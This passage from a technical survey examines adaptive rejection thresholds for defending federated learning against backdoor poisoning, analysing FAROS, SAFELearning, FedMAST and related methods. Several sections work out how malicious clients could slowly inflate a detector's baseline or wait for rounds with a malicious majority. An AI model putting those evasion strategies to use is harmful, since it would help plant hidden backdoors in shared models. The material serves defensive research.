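$\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the totals across the round's clients. It puts the three measures on a common scale, gives less weight to a measure on which clients differ widely in that round, and avoids counting the same anomaly twice when two measures are correlated. This reweighting is the adaptive part of the method. Like the standard deviation, an ordinary covariance matrix is sensitive to extreme updates, so a malicious client can affect the weight of each measure.

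The measures worked far better in combination than alone. Huang and colleagues tested them against edge-case PGD, an attack that plants the backdoor in rare inputs and keeps the malicious model within a set distance of the shared one. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was 55% without a defence, between 54% and 67% with any one measure, 6.6% with Manhattan length and cosine similarity, and 3.1% with all three measures. When the researchers replaced the covariance step with rescaling by each measure's maximum, the ASR rose to 62%.

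Once the server has the scores, it keeps a fixed share of the clients, choosing those with the lowest scores. A share of 30% worked best in Huang and colleagues' tests, so with ten clients per round, the server keeps three and rejects seven.

Keeping a fixed share of clients means ranking them by score, without setting a threshold. The server rejects seven clients whether their scores are very abnormal or almost identical to those of the three it keeps. With no attacker in the round, the false positive rate is 70%. With one malicious client, which the server rejects, the rate is still 67%, because six of the nine honest updates are also rejected. Despite this high error rate, the method can have a low ASR, because averaging three honest updates still moves the model in a useful direction. The method disadvantages clients with unusual data, who may almost never be among the three.

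Huang and colleagues found that keeping any share from 10% to 70% of the updates held the attack success rate (ASR) low, and inferred that the exact choice matters little. In that test, though, only one client in ten was malicious, and it attacked only every tenth round. If four of the ten were malicious, a server that kept seven updates would accept at least one malicious update. In their test of DBA, an attack that splits the trigger between several clients, four in ten clients were malicious in every round and the ASR was 10%.

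Kim and colleagues tested Multi-Metrics under harder conditions. Four of 20 clients attacked in every round, the data were more unevenly divided, and there were 100 classes. Multi-Metrics had a mean ASR of 94% and a main-task accuracy of 33%, against 53% for plain averaging. Kim and colleagues were promoting a rival detector and may not have tuned this one well, but a rule that discards most honest updates might be expected to lose 20 points of accuracy when each client holds data that few others have. Fenaux and colleagues have since broken both FLAME and Multi-Metrics with attacks tailored to them.

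### FAROS: adapting the score to the spread of updates

FAROS extends an earlier defence called Scope, which exaggerates the largest weight changes in each update so that a faint backdoor stands out. Scope always exaggerates by the same amount. Hu and colleagues argue that an attacker can vary the balance between a strong attack and a hidden one, and that no fixed amount suits both. FAROS sets the amount from the current round:

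1. The server normalises the updates so that their lengths do not matter.
2. It averages them, measures each update's cosine distance from the average, and takes the variance of those distances. This is the dispersion, $D_t$.
3. It calculates a scaling factor, where $\varphi_{\max}$ is a preset maximum and $k$ sets how quickly the factor falls:

$$\varphi_t = 1 + (\varphi_{\max} - 1)\,e^{-kD_t}$$

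4. It raises the size of every weight change to the power $\varphi_t$ and keeps the sign.
5. It adds up each client's cosine distances to all the others. The clients with the smallest totals form the core set, and the server averages their scaled updates to get a reference point.
6. It keeps a fixed number of clients, those closest to the reference point, and averages their original updates.

Raising weight changes of 0.9 and 0.3 to the power $\varphi_t = 2$ gives 0.81 and 0.09. The ratio between them grows from three to nine, so the largest changes have more influence on the update's apparent direction. With illustrative values of $\varphi_{\max} = 3$ and $k = 10$, $\varphi_t$ is 3 when the dispersion is zero, 2.2 when it is 0.05 and 1.3 when it is 0.2. The server therefore magnifies small differences when updates are close together, but leaves differences nearly unchanged when updates are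 spread out, so as not to penalise honest clients with unusual data.

FAROS stops adapting at step 4. Its last step keeps the same number of clients in every round, as Multi-Metrics does, so FAROS has an adaptive score but no adaptive threshold.

Hu and colleagues simulated 200 clients, with 20 participating in each round, for 500 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 300 on EMNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The data were non-IID, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.4. They do not state how many clients were malicious, and they refer readers to the Scope paper for settings they leave out. They compared FAROS with plain averaging, Scope and two older defences: Multi-Krum, which averages several of the updates that Krum ranks best, and Weak-DP, which clips updates and adds noise. Constrain-and-scale, one of the three attacks, trains the malicious model to stay close to the shared one. The table gives the ASR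 in percent.

| Dataset and attack | FedAvg | Multi-Krum | Weak-DP | Scope | FAROS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, model replacement | 65.21 | 2.87 | 19.11 | 1.62 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, constrain-and-scale | 13.88 | 26.76 | 24.64 | 4.56 | 3.43 |
| CIFAR-10, edge-case PGD | 63.65 | 56.71 | 15.75 | 5.12 | 2.67 |
| EMNIST, model replacement | 95.67 | 35.89 | 9.21 | 5.74 | 1.82 |
| EMNIST, constrain-and-scale | 53.23 | 14.18 | 51.45 | 4.84 | 2.16 |
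| EMNIST, edge-case PGD | 88.37 | 29.97 | 85.02 | 16.12 | 3.78 |

FAROS has the lowest ASR in every row. Its main-task accuracy was never more than 2.3 percentage points below that of plain averaging.

These figures come from the paper's tables, and several differ from those in its text. For edge-case PGD on EMNIST, the table has 3.78% for FAROS and 16.12% for Scope, while the text has 5.78% and 6.12%. If the text is right, the largest improvement over Scope almost disappears. For the same attack on CIFAR-10, the table has 2.67% for FAROS, while the text has 4.67%.

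The ablation, which tests the two new components separately on CIFAR-10, is less favourable to adaptive scaling.

| Version | ASR, model replacement | ASR, edge-case PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 0.71% | 6.02% |
| Scope with adaptive scaling | 0.73% | 8.23% |
| Scope with the core set | 0.66% | 6.94% |
| FAROS (both) | 0.65% | 4.42% |

Adaptive scaling alone did worse than the fixed method it replaces, and against edge-case PGD the gap was more than two points. The core set alone also did worse against that attack. Only the combination improved on Scope. Hu and colleagues attribute this to synergy between the components, which is plausible because stronger scaling might need a steadier reference point.

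The ablation results could also be due to chance. The main results and the ablation both include Scope and FAROS against edge-case PGD on CIFAR-10, but their figures differ by 0.9 points for Scope and 1.75 for FAROS. The improvement from 6.02% to 4.42% is similar in size, at 1.6 points. Neither table gives a spread over repeated runs, so it is unclear from the ablation whether the combination helps or whether adaptive scaling alone hurts.

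Hu and colleagues treat low dispersion as a sign of a hidden attack, but a round of honest clients with similar data would also have low dispersion. They acknowledge that high dispersion can mean either an aggressive attack or very varied honest data.

An attacker can also change the dispersion on purpose. With the invented settings used earlier, suppose that 20 updates lie at about the same distance from the average, so that $D_t$ is close to zero and the factor is close to 3. If two of these clients are malicious and send updates whose cosine distance is greater by 1, the dispersion rises to about 0.09 and the factor falls to about 1.8. The server will probably reject those two, but it now magnifies the differences of a third, better hidden malicious client much less. Whether this would work in practice is unknown. Hu and colleagues used three existing attacks and report no test with an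 attacker who targets the adaptive rule.

### When the clients being judged supply the statistics

All these methods calculate what counts as normal from the current round's updates, which may include the attacker's. They rely on the assumption of an honest majority, meaning that fewer than half of the clients in the round are malicious.

An honest majority limits an attacker's influence on a median but does not remove it. The MAD's breakdown point of 50% means only that a minority cannot push it up without limit. For example, if six honest clients have scores of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5, the MAD rule with a cut-off of 3.5 puts the threshold at 2.03. If four malicious clients then join and all score 3.5, the median rises from 1.25 to 1.45, the MAD rises from 0.15 to 0.40, and the threshold rises to 3.53. All four malicious clients pass, even though their scores are more than twice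 the highest honest score.

The assumption also has to hold in every round, and random sampling can break it even when most clients in the federation are honest. With 200 clients and 20 drawn per round, as in the FAROS experiments, suppose that 40 of the 200 are malicious. The average round then contains four malicious clients. The probability that a round contains at least ten is

$$P(X \ge 10) = \sum_{x=10}^{20} \frac{\binom{40}{x}\binom{160}{20-x}}{\binom{200}{20}} \approx 0.001445$$

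or about one round in 690. Over 500 rounds, the chance of at least one such round is $1 - (1 - 0.001445)^{500}$, which is about 51%. Ten out of 20 is enough to cause trouble. With an even number of scores, the median is the average of the middle two, and one of those can then be malicious.

The risk depends heavily on how many clients the server draws.

| Clients drawn per round, from 200 with 40 malicious | Rounds in which at least half are malicious | Chance of at least one in 500 rounds |
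|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 34 | Almost certain |
| 20 | 1 in 690 | 51% |
| 50 | About 1 in 90 million | 0.0006% |

The chance that malicious clients make up at least half of the sample depends just as heavily on their share of all clients. If 60 of the 200 clients are malicious and the server draws 20, this happens in 3.9% of rounds, or about 20 rounds in 500. The operator does not know the true share, but can repeat the calculation for the largest share the system is meant to withstand and choose the sample size accordingly.

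A bad round does not guarantee a lasting backdoor, since later honest updates may erase it. But the attacker can choose when to attack. Obioma and colleagues assume, as many researchers do, that malicious clients can communicate with each other. If so, they can count how many of them the server has drawn each round and train honestly until there are enough to attack. A rule that uses only the current round's updates cannot detect them while they train honestly.

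Many experiments cannot reveal this weakness. All 20 clients took part in every round of Kim and colleagues' tests, so the malicious share was always exactly a fifth. Nguyen and colleagues varied participation when they tested FLAME. They drew between 60 and 90 clients at random from a pool of 100 that included 25 malicious ones, and FLAME removed the backdoor in every round. But even a round of 60 clients that included all 25 would have been only 42% malicious. When Nguyen and colleagues raised the malicious share above half in a separate test, FLAME failed. Huang and colleagues found that Multi-Metrics and every other defence they compared also failed when half of all clients were malicious, because the sample then often had a malicious majority.

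Adjusting $c$, the cluster size, or the share kept does not help in such a round, because the honest clients are the ones that look unusual. The server needs a reference from outside the round, so FedMAST, the detector in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, also compares new updates with ones it accepted earlier.

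## Setting the threshold from earlier rounds

Clients in the current round cannot change the scores from earlier rounds, so a history-based threshold can still work in a round where most clients happen to be malicious. But malicious clients may have taken part in those earlier rounds too, and their scores may still be in the baseline window.

### SAFELearning: a threshold under secure aggregation

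*SAFELearning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a history-based threshold for servers that use secure aggregation, which hides each client's update behind random masks that cancel in the sum. Suppose two clients have the values 5 and 3 and agree on a random number, 40. The first adds it and sends 45, the second subtracts it and sends −37, and the server learns only the total, 8. In practice, clients mask every weight and share masks with several partners. If a client drops out, the remaining clients can help remove its masks.

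With only one total per round, the server has nothing to compare. SAFELearning therefore divides the clients into random subgroups each round and shows the server the higher-order bits of each subgroup's total. The lower-order bits stay masked, which limits what the totals reveal about individual clients. The protocol also hides subgroup membership from the clients, so malicious clients cannot spread themselves evenly to make all the totals look alike.

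This exposes model replacement, in which a lone malicious client among 1,000 equally weighted clients must multiply its update by about 1,000. In a subgroup of 37, the multiplied update moves the subgroup's average about 27 times as far as the attacker wants to move the shared model. The same averaging would shrink a malicious update of ordinary length to 1/37 of its size, so the method offers little protection against attacks that work without scaling up the update.

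In each round, the server does the following:

1. It computes the Euclidean distance between each subgroup's visible average and the shared model.
2. It takes the standard deviation of these distances, $s_t$.
3. It computes the threshold from the last $T$ rounds, where $\rho$ is an expansion factor that leaves room for ordinary variation:

$$\xi_t = \frac{\rho}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} s_{t-j}$$

4. If $s_t$ is above $\xi_t$, it replaces the farthest subgroup with the current shared model, which sets that subgroup's distance to zero. It then recomputes $s_t$ and repeats this step until $s_t$ is no longer above the threshold.

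For example, if the last five deviations were 0.50, 0.48, 0.47, 0.46 and 0.44, their average is 0.47, and $\rho = 1.2$ gives a threshold of 0.564.

The published algorithm does not make clear whether the server stores the deviation from before or after it replaces subgroups, so implementers have to choose. If the server stores the earlier value, an attack that it catches still loosens the next threshold. With $T = 5$, one round at ten times the normal deviation raises the threshold from 1.2 to 3.36 times the normal deviation.

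The zeros in step 4 can also cause the server to replace honest subgroups. Suppose 26 honest subgroups have distances near 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the server has replaced one malicious subgroup. The new zero raises the standard deviation to about 0.20, well above a threshold of 0.06, so the server then replaces every honest subgroup too. This doesn't happen if honest distances are close to zero, as they may be when only the higher-order bits are visible.

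### What SAFELearning's tests found

Zhang and colleagues simulated 1,000 clients training an image classifier on CIFAR-10, with non-IID data and 27 subgroups. With $\rho = 1.2$, they tested attacks near convergence that lasted one round or five. In most settings, the server detected the attack in every round, caught nearly all the malicious clients and flagged no subgroup made up only of honest clients. The model did not learn the backdoor, and its main-task accuracy did not fall.

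Another experiment used malicious clients that attacked in every round. With five such clients, the server missed some in the first few rounds, when honest updates varied most, but later training erased the backdoor. With many more, the model learned the backdoor but failed to converge on the main task.

The false positive rate of zero covers only subgroups with no malicious client. When the server replaces a subgroup that contains one malicious client, it also discards about 36 honest updates. If five malicious clients were in five different subgroups, the server would discard about 180 honest updates a round, or 18% of them, and record no false positives.

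Near convergence, training stalled when malicious clients outnumbered the subgroups, because the server replaced most subgroups with the unchanged model. This protects the model from the backdoor, but an attacker who only wants to stop training can do so easily. In a pool of 1,000 clients, 28 malicious ones (less than 3%) are enough to outnumber 27 subgroups. Random assignment would put at least one of them in about 65% of the subgroups.

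### Raising the baseline a little every round

A threshold that follows recent deviations also follows deviations that an attacker has inflated. Suppose malicious clients keep the deviation exactly at the limit in every round, so that $s_t = \xi_t$. If it then grows by a constant factor $g$ per round, the deviation $j$ rounds ago was $s_t\,g^{-j}$. Substituting this into SAFELearning's rule and dividing by $s_t$ gives

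$$1 = \frac{\rho}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} g^{-j}$$

With $\rho = 1.2$ and $T = 5$, the sum must equal $5/1.2 \approx 4.17$, so $g \approx 1.064$. With $T = 10$, it must equal 8.33, so $g \approx 1.035$. The threshold therefore grows by about 6% a round for $T = 5$ and 3.5% for $T = 10$ without the server replacing anything.

| Rounds in the window, $T$ | Growth per round | Rounds to double | Rounds to grow tenfold |
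|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.4% | 11 | 37 |
| 10 | 3.5% | 20 | 68 |
| 50 | 0.7% | 94 | 312 |

These are the maximum rates once growth is steady. Malicious clients don't see the threshold or the other subgroups' totals, so they would have to estimate the threshold and stay below it. But clients that aim for 10% above the recent average instead of 20% still raise a five-round threshold by about 3.3% a round.

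Zhang and colleagues anticipated gradual manipulation and gave two reasons it should fail. In their preliminary experiments, a backdoor worked only if malicious clients multiplied their updates by at least a certain factor, even when the attack continued over several rounds. They also found that honest clients' deviation normally falls as the model converges, so malicious clients that start late should cause a visible jump. They argued that malicious clients that start at the beginning would disrupt the main task and so defeat their own purpose.

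The minimum factor applies to planting the backdoor, but malicious clients can inflate the baseline without planting anything. Two of them could send large, harmless updates in exactly opposite directions. Random assignment puts them in different subgroups about 96% of the time. Each would then push its subgroup away from the shared model, but their effects would cancel in the overall average and leave the main task almost undisturbed. Once the threshold was high enough, they could send the backdoor at the scale it needs.

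Falling honest deviation doesn't prevent this either. An attacker present from early on only has to hold the deviation at its early level, which is well within a limit 20% above the recent average. In the invented example from the first section, honest updates shrank by a factor of 8.6 between rounds 10 and 400. If honest deviation fell as much, the threshold in round 400 would be 8.6 times too high, and the malicious clients would never have reached the limit.

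Nobody appears to have tested this attack on SAFELearning. The five-round attack is too short to show whether it works, because five rounds at the limit, starting from a steady history with $T = 5$, raise the threshold only from 1.2 to about 1.6 times the honest deviation.

### Slow poisoning in older anomaly detectors

Researchers in network security studied the same problem before federated learning existed. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed a detector that averages recent data points to find a centre and accepts a new point if it lies within a fixed radius. The attacker wants the detector to accept a target point outside that radius. The best strategy is to keep sending points at the edge of the accepted region nearest the target, so that each one moves the centre towards it.

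If the detector keeps only the last $n$ points, $i$ malicious points move the centre by $i/n$ radii. If it keeps every point, they move it by at most $\ln(1 + i/n)$ radii, because each new point counts for less than the one before. The table shows how many malicious points the attacker needs when $n = 100$ and no honest points arrive in between.

| Distance to move the centre | Window of the last 100 points | Every point kept, starting from 100 |
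|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | 100 | 172 |
| 3 radii | 300 | 1,909 |
| 5 radii | 500 | 14,741 |

Keeping every point is much safer, but the detector then barely adapts when honest data change, which was the reason for updating it.

Honest points help a great deal. Each malicious point pushes the centre forward by $1/n$ radii. Each honest point, which on average lies at the original centre, pulls it back by $D/n$, where $D$ is how far the centre has already moved. If a share $\nu$ of the points is malicious, the two forces balance when

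$$\nu = (1-\nu)\,D, \qquad\text{so}\qquad D = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

An attacker who supplies 20% of the points cannot move the centre by more than a quarter of a radius on average, however long the attack lasts. In Kloft and Laskov's simulation with real web traffic, the formula predicted that one exploit would need 15.2% of the traffic. The attack failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%.

This bound assumes that honest data do not drift and that the detector keeps accepting honest points. As the centre moves, some honest points fall outside the radius and no longer pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore added a safeguard that monitors the false positive rate. If the rate exceeds a set limit, the detector returns to a saved safe state and stops learning for a while.

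SAFELearning's rule is more vulnerable than this detector in two ways. First, its limit is a multiple of its own baseline, so the growth compounds, whereas the detector's radius is fixed and its centre moves by equal steps. Second, honest clients do less to keep the baseline down, because the server stores one deviation per round and a single malicious client may be able to inflate it. The baseline comes back down only in rounds without malicious clients.

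Suppose the honest deviation is 1 and malicious clients hold the deviation at the limit in a random share $f$ of rounds. The average limit $L$ then settles where

$$L = \rho\,\bigl(fL + 1 - f\bigr), \qquad\text{so}\qquad L = \frac{\rho(1-f)}{1-\rho f}$$

With $\rho = 1.2$, the average limit settles at 1.5 if malicious clients attack in half of the rounds and at 6 if they attack in 80%. Above 83%, it has no upper bound. Large rounds are therefore a disadvantage, because if 1% of a very large population is malicious, a random draw of 1,000 clients almost always includes at least one malicious client.

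Excluding flagged data from the baseline does not stop slow poisoning. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, attacked a detector that learns the normal pattern of traffic on a backbone network and flags departures from it. The detector missed 4% of attacks when its training data were clean. Adding 10% more traffic to the affected links for one week raised the miss rate to 24%. Increasing the traffic by 5% a week for three weeks instead raised it to 50%.

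The slow version works because the detector retrains every week. In *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), the server removes the anomalies it detects before retraining, but the small increase in the first week passes and becomes part of the detector's baseline. A slightly larger increase then passes in the second week.

ANTIDOTE learns the normal traffic pattern using the median absolute deviation (MAD) instead of variance, and it sets its threshold from the median and MAD. Rubinstein and colleagues reported that poisoning then had little effect. But they tested slow poisoning on simulated traffic whose pattern stayed the same from week to week, because their real six-month dataset changed too much for the original detector to work consistently. They noted that a detector cannot easily tell benign drift from poisoning. Benign drift occurs throughout federated training, so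 a robust statistic alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

### When the window keeps only accepted scores

Storing only accepted scores also causes the opposite problem, where the threshold tightens even when nobody attacks. The server rejects the most extreme honest scores, so the stored scores vary less than honest scores do overall. This makes the next threshold tighter, which excludes more honest scores from the window.

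Suppose honest scores follow a standard normal distribution, and the server rejects anything more than two standard deviations from the mean in either direction. If it accepts only scores between $-a$ and $a$, the standard deviation of the accepted scores is

$$\sigma(a) = \sqrt{1 - \frac{2a\,\varphi(a)}{2\Phi(a)-1}}$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability. The next threshold is $2\sigma(a)$. Repeating the calculation each time the window has completely refilled gives these values.

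| Times the window has refilled | Threshold | Honest scores rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 4.6% |
| 1 | 1.76 | 7.9% |
| 2 | 1.64 | 10.0% |
| 3 | 1.58 | 11.5% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 13.1% |
| Eventually | 1.45 | 14.7% |

The threshold settles near 1.45, where $2\sigma(a) = a$, and the false positive rate is more than three times what the operator intended. If the rule flags only high scores, the effect is smaller. The threshold then settles near 1.73, and the server rejects 4.2% of honest scores instead of 2.3%.

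The threshold's stability depends heavily on the multiplier. With a two-sided rule at three standard deviations, the threshold hardly moves, and the false positive rate rises only from 0.27% to about 0.31%. With a multiplier below $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73, the threshold keeps shrinking towards zero. This is because scores in a narrow range are spread almost evenly, and the standard deviation of evenly spread scores is their maximum distance from the centre divided by $\sqrt{3}$.

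An operator who knows the distribution of the missing scores can correct for them. If honest scores are normal, dividing the measured standard deviation by 0.88 keeps the two-sided rule's threshold at 2.00. Honest scores are rarely normal in practice, though, so a safer option is to let rejected scores influence the threshold by an amount that doesn't depend on their size.

### Tracking a quantile

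Quantile tracking adjusts a limit from round to round by counting how many updates are above or below it. Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues (2019) introduced it to federated learning in *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping* to choose a clipping length for privacy, not to detect attacks, but a server could adjust a rejection threshold in the same way.

The operator chooses a target share $\gamma$ of updates that should fall below the limit. If $b_t$ is the share that actually did in round $t$, the next limit is

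$$C_{t+1} = C_t\, e^{-\eta\,(b_t-\gamma)}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the steps. Suppose the limit is 1.0, the target is 50%, $\eta$ is 0.2, and 16 of 20 updates are shorter than the limit. Then $b_t = 0.8$, and the next limit is $e^{-0.2 \times 0.3} \approx 0.94$. The server needs only one bit from each client, which says whether its update was below the limit, so the method can work with secure aggregation.

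An update a million times longer than the limit counts the same as one barely longer than it. Because $b_t$ is between 0 and 1, the limit in this example can rise by at most 10.5% or fall by at most 9.5% in one round.

Malicious clients can still raise the limit by always exceeding it or by falsely reporting that they did. If they make up a share $p$ of every round, the limit settles where a share $\gamma/(1-p)$ of honest updates lies below it. With a target of $\gamma = 50\%$ and 20% malicious clients, the limit settles at the 62.5th percentile of honest updates instead of the median. This shift is modest and does not grow over time.

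A high target removes this protection. With a target of 90% and the same 20% of malicious clients, at most 80% of updates can fall below the limit, so the limit rises by at least 2% every round without end. To prevent this, the operator must choose a target below $1-p$, where $p$ is the largest malicious share the system has to withstand. A server that rejects updates can track the median and set its threshold at a fixed multiple of it. Using the median itself would discard half of the honest updates.

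The attacker loses more by exceeding the limit when the server rejects long updates than when it clips them. A clipped update still enters the model at the maximum length, so a malicious client can raise the limit and push the model toward the backdoor in the same round. If the server rejects the update, the client can still raise the limit but has no influence on the model in that round.

### FedMAST: a history of accepted updates

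FedMAST, the detector in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, combines the current round with earlier ones. For every update, it measures 22 features, such as the length, the angle to the average and the share of the change in the last layers. It converts each feature into a distance from the round's median in scaled MADs, then calculates three scores:

- **Round score:** how unusual the client's features are compared with those of other clients in the round.
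- **Pair score:** how unusual two related features are together. Features that are each 2.5 scaled MADs from the median give a pair score of about 3.5.
- **History score:** how far the client's position within its round differs from the positions of clients that the server accepted in earlier rounds.

The server flags a client if at least two of these scores exceed their thresholds. It computes each of the three thresholds from the current round, as the median score plus three scaled MADs. For the history score, it then removes outliers and recalculates the threshold, but never sets it below half its original value.

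FedMAST therefore uses history to calculate a score and the current round to set the threshold. An attacker who controls a majority of the clients in the round can still distort that threshold, but the history also provides separate checks. For instance, if the accepted clients are much farther from the historical norm than the rejected ones, the server has probably accepted the wrong group, so it chooses again.

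Several rules govern what happens around the two-out-of-three vote:

- **Warm-up:** without a stored history, the server spends two rounds collecting one.
- **Minimum acceptance:** if fewer than five clients remain, it takes back the least suspicious flagged clients until it has five, except those with the strongest evidence against them.
- **Quarantine:** if anything about the round looks suspicious, it uses the median of each weight instead of the average and adds nothing to the history.
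- **Admission to the history:** in reliable rounds, it stores an accepted client's features only if the client's highest score is no greater than the round's median. The rolling window covers 20 rounds.

Storing only the less suspicious half or so of each round is an extreme form of the selection that tightened the threshold in the previous example. It does less harm here because the threshold comes from the current round. If a narrow history doubles every client's history score, the median and MAD double too, and the server flags the same clients. FedMAST's fixed limits do not adjust. For example, the server ignores the historical norm if clients' median distance from it exceeds 100.

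The server also keeps a separate score for each client, as a running average over the rounds in which the client appears. The score measures whether the client's changes are spread over unusually many directions rather than concentrated in a few. After a client has appeared five times, the server can flag it on this score alone. When each round draws 10 clients from 100, five appearances take about 50 rounds on average. In a federation of millions, most clients would never appear that often.

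On CIFAR-10, with 10 clients per round for 200 rounds, FedMAST kept the ASR low against all six attacks in its main tests. In the table, the ASR is an average over the last 100 rounds, and the error rates cover the whole run.

| Attack | Malicious clients per round | ASR, best rival tested | ASR, FedMAST | Malicious updates accepted | Honest updates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain-and-scale | 1 | 85.7% | 2.6% | 3.5% | 16.3% |
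| Neurotoxin | 1 | 94.4% | 1.1% | 0% | 10.4% |
| BC-Layers (poisons critical layers) | 1 | 100.0% | 1.0% | 0% | 15.4% |
| LGA (follows honest directions layer by layer) | 3 | 94.7% | 1.6% | 7.7% | 23.8% |
| DBA (splits the trigger) | 4 | 89.5% | 0.9% | 0% | 4.2% |
| 3DFed (coordinates clients and uses decoys) | 3 | 85.3% | 1.2% | 0% | 9.8% |

These results give little evidence about the rolling history, because the server did not use one. It started with a frozen history from 50 rounds of training without an attack. A real operator can get such a history only from rounds that they know were clean.

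One test ran constrain-and-scale against the rolling history from the first round, when the server had no stored history. The server accepted the malicious updates in both warm-up rounds, and the ASR reached about 20%. The server then rejected all 98 remaining malicious updates. This suggests that two contaminated rounds need not ruin the baseline, but the attack was not designed to shift the history slowly.

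FedMAST's use of history helped most against LGA. Removing the components that rely on it lowered the true positive rate from 99.7% to 67.5% and raised the ASR from 1.2% to 5.7%. The comparison with previously accepted clients contributed little by itself, flagging only 1.8% of the malicious updates in the main test, while the running score for each client flagged 89%. Against DBA, removing the history score left the ASR unchanged but raised the false positive rate during the attack from 0% to 9.1%.

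Quarantine may stop the rolling history from updating. In the main tests, the server treated every DBA attack round and 98.3% of LGA attack rounds as suspicious. A rolling history would have gained data in only three of the LGA run's 181 attack rounds. This would have made the history hard to poison, but increasingly out of date as honest updates changed.

The history might also stall without an attack. The threshold for the running score is the 85th percentile of clients' scores or a fixed minimum of 0.5, whichever is higher. When the percentile is higher, about 15% of clients exceed the threshold even if all are honest, and one such client is enough to make a round suspicious. If 15 of 100 clients exceed it, a random draw of ten includes at least one of them 82% of the time. It would help to check how often the rolling history updates in a run without attackers before using it.

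### Protecting the baseline window

The main safeguards limit slow poisoning in different ways, and each has a cost.

| Safeguard | Effect on slow poisoning | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute cap on the threshold | Ends growth at a known level | A cap that suits early rounds is loose in later ones |
| Longer window | Slows growth | The threshold falls more slowly as honest updates shrink |
| Clean reference | Gives the attacker nothing to shift | It is hard to obtain and can go out of date |
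| Limit on change per round | Slows growth and prevents sudden jumps | The threshold may lag behind real changes in training |

In the invented example from the first section, a cap of 5 suits round 10, but a sensible threshold in round 400 is 0.7. The cap would therefore let the threshold grow about sevenfold, which takes about 58 rounds at 3.5% a round. A lower cap for later training would help, but to set it the operator has to know roughly how small honest updates will become.

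Lengthening SAFELearning's window from 5 to 50 rounds cuts the maximum growth from 6.4% to 0.7% a round, but the threshold then includes older and larger deviations. If honest deviation falls by 0.55% a round, as the average length does in the invented example, a five-round threshold is about 1.22 times the current honest deviation and a 50-round threshold is about 1.38 times. The longer window initially lets the attacker deviate 14% more but makes further gains much slower, so it is usually the better choice for a long training run.

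A reference from earlier rounds removes the attacker's influence only if those rounds contained no malicious updates. A frozen history also describes the model at an earlier stage of training. FedMAST reduces this problem by storing each client's position relative to its round, which may change less than raw lengths. Another option is to compute a new reference every round from a trusted client or clean data on the server. BaFFLe, the detector that checks accuracy on held-out data, uses earlier versions of the shared model as its reference.

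Limiting the threshold's rise to a fixed percentage each round only delays the attacker. At 1% a round, the threshold can grow 2.7-fold in 100 rounds and 145-fold in 500. Limiting each rise to 1% of the original threshold is stricter, because the threshold can then only double in 100 rounds and reach six times its original value in 500. Forbidding any rise prevents inflation, but a single round with an unusually low threshold would then keep it low permanently.

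A longer window works well with a cap tied to a trusted measurement. Suppose the server uses SAFELearning's rule with a 50-round window and never lets the threshold exceed twice the value computed from a fresh clean reference. Malicious clients that start from a steady baseline would need about 100 rounds at the limit to double the threshold, and the cap would then stop them from raising it further. They could still use up to twice the normal limit in every later round, so the operator has to check that a backdoor of that size does little damage.

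## Changing the threshold after an attack is observed

A server can keep a lenient threshold until it detects signs of an attack, then tighten the threshold or give less weight to particular clients. If attacks are rare, this keeps many honest updates that a permanently strict threshold would reject. But the server has to detect the attack first, and it gets no signal from the malicious updates it misses.

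### What the server can observe

The number of flagged updates can mislead a server, even though flags are the most direct sign of an attack. Suppose a round has 20 clients and the detector has a false positive rate of 5%. With no attacker, the detector flags one honest update per round on average. If one of the 20 clients is malicious and always evades detection, the average falls to 0.95. A successful attack therefore produces slightly fewer flags than no attack, and a server that relaxes its threshold when flags become rare will also relax it during this attack.

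A jump in scores across a whole round can be a sign of an attack even if no single update crosses the threshold. It can also have a harmless cause, such as a different mix of phones being online at night.

Accuracy on clean data rarely reveals a backdoor, so the server has to look for the trigger. Trigger reconstruction searches for a small pattern that makes the model give the same label to every image containing it. If a very small pattern is enough, the model probably has a backdoor. The server runs this search on the combined model, so it can expose an attack that passed the detector. It is unlikely to find a semantic backdoor such as the green car, because that attack doesn't add a pattern to the image.

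### Adding up evidence about one client

A malicious client that stays inside the threshold may never have a suspicious round, but its scores may be slightly too high too often. A cumulative-sum test adds up the excess. The server keeps a running total for each client and updates it whenever the client takes part:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

Here $x_t$ is the client's score in its $t$-th appearance, and $k$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The server raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a level $h$. $S_t$ cannot fall below zero, so a client cannot accumulate low scores to offset the high scores of a later attack.

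In this invented example, scores are in scaled MADs above the round's median, with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 4$.

| Appearance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious client's score | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Its running total | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Honest client's score | 0.3 | −0.8 | 2.1 | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| Its running total | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |

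The malicious client triggers the alarm at its sixth appearance, although none of its scores comes near a single-round cut-off of 3.5. The honest client has the highest single score in the table, but its total returns to zero.

The allowance also sets how much steady deviation the server tolerates. A malicious client that scores 1.2 every time triggers the alarm after six appearances, one that scores 0.6 triggers it after just over 40, and one that scores 0.5 never triggers it.

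Raising $h$ reduces false alarms but delays detection. Suppose honest scores are independent and normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 20 clients take part in each round. By a standard approximation, there is then one false alarm in about 340 appearances (17 rounds) when $h = 4$, and one in about 950 rounds when $h = 8$. But detecting a malicious client whose scores average 1.0 takes about 16 appearances when $h = 8$, compared with 8 when $h = 4$.

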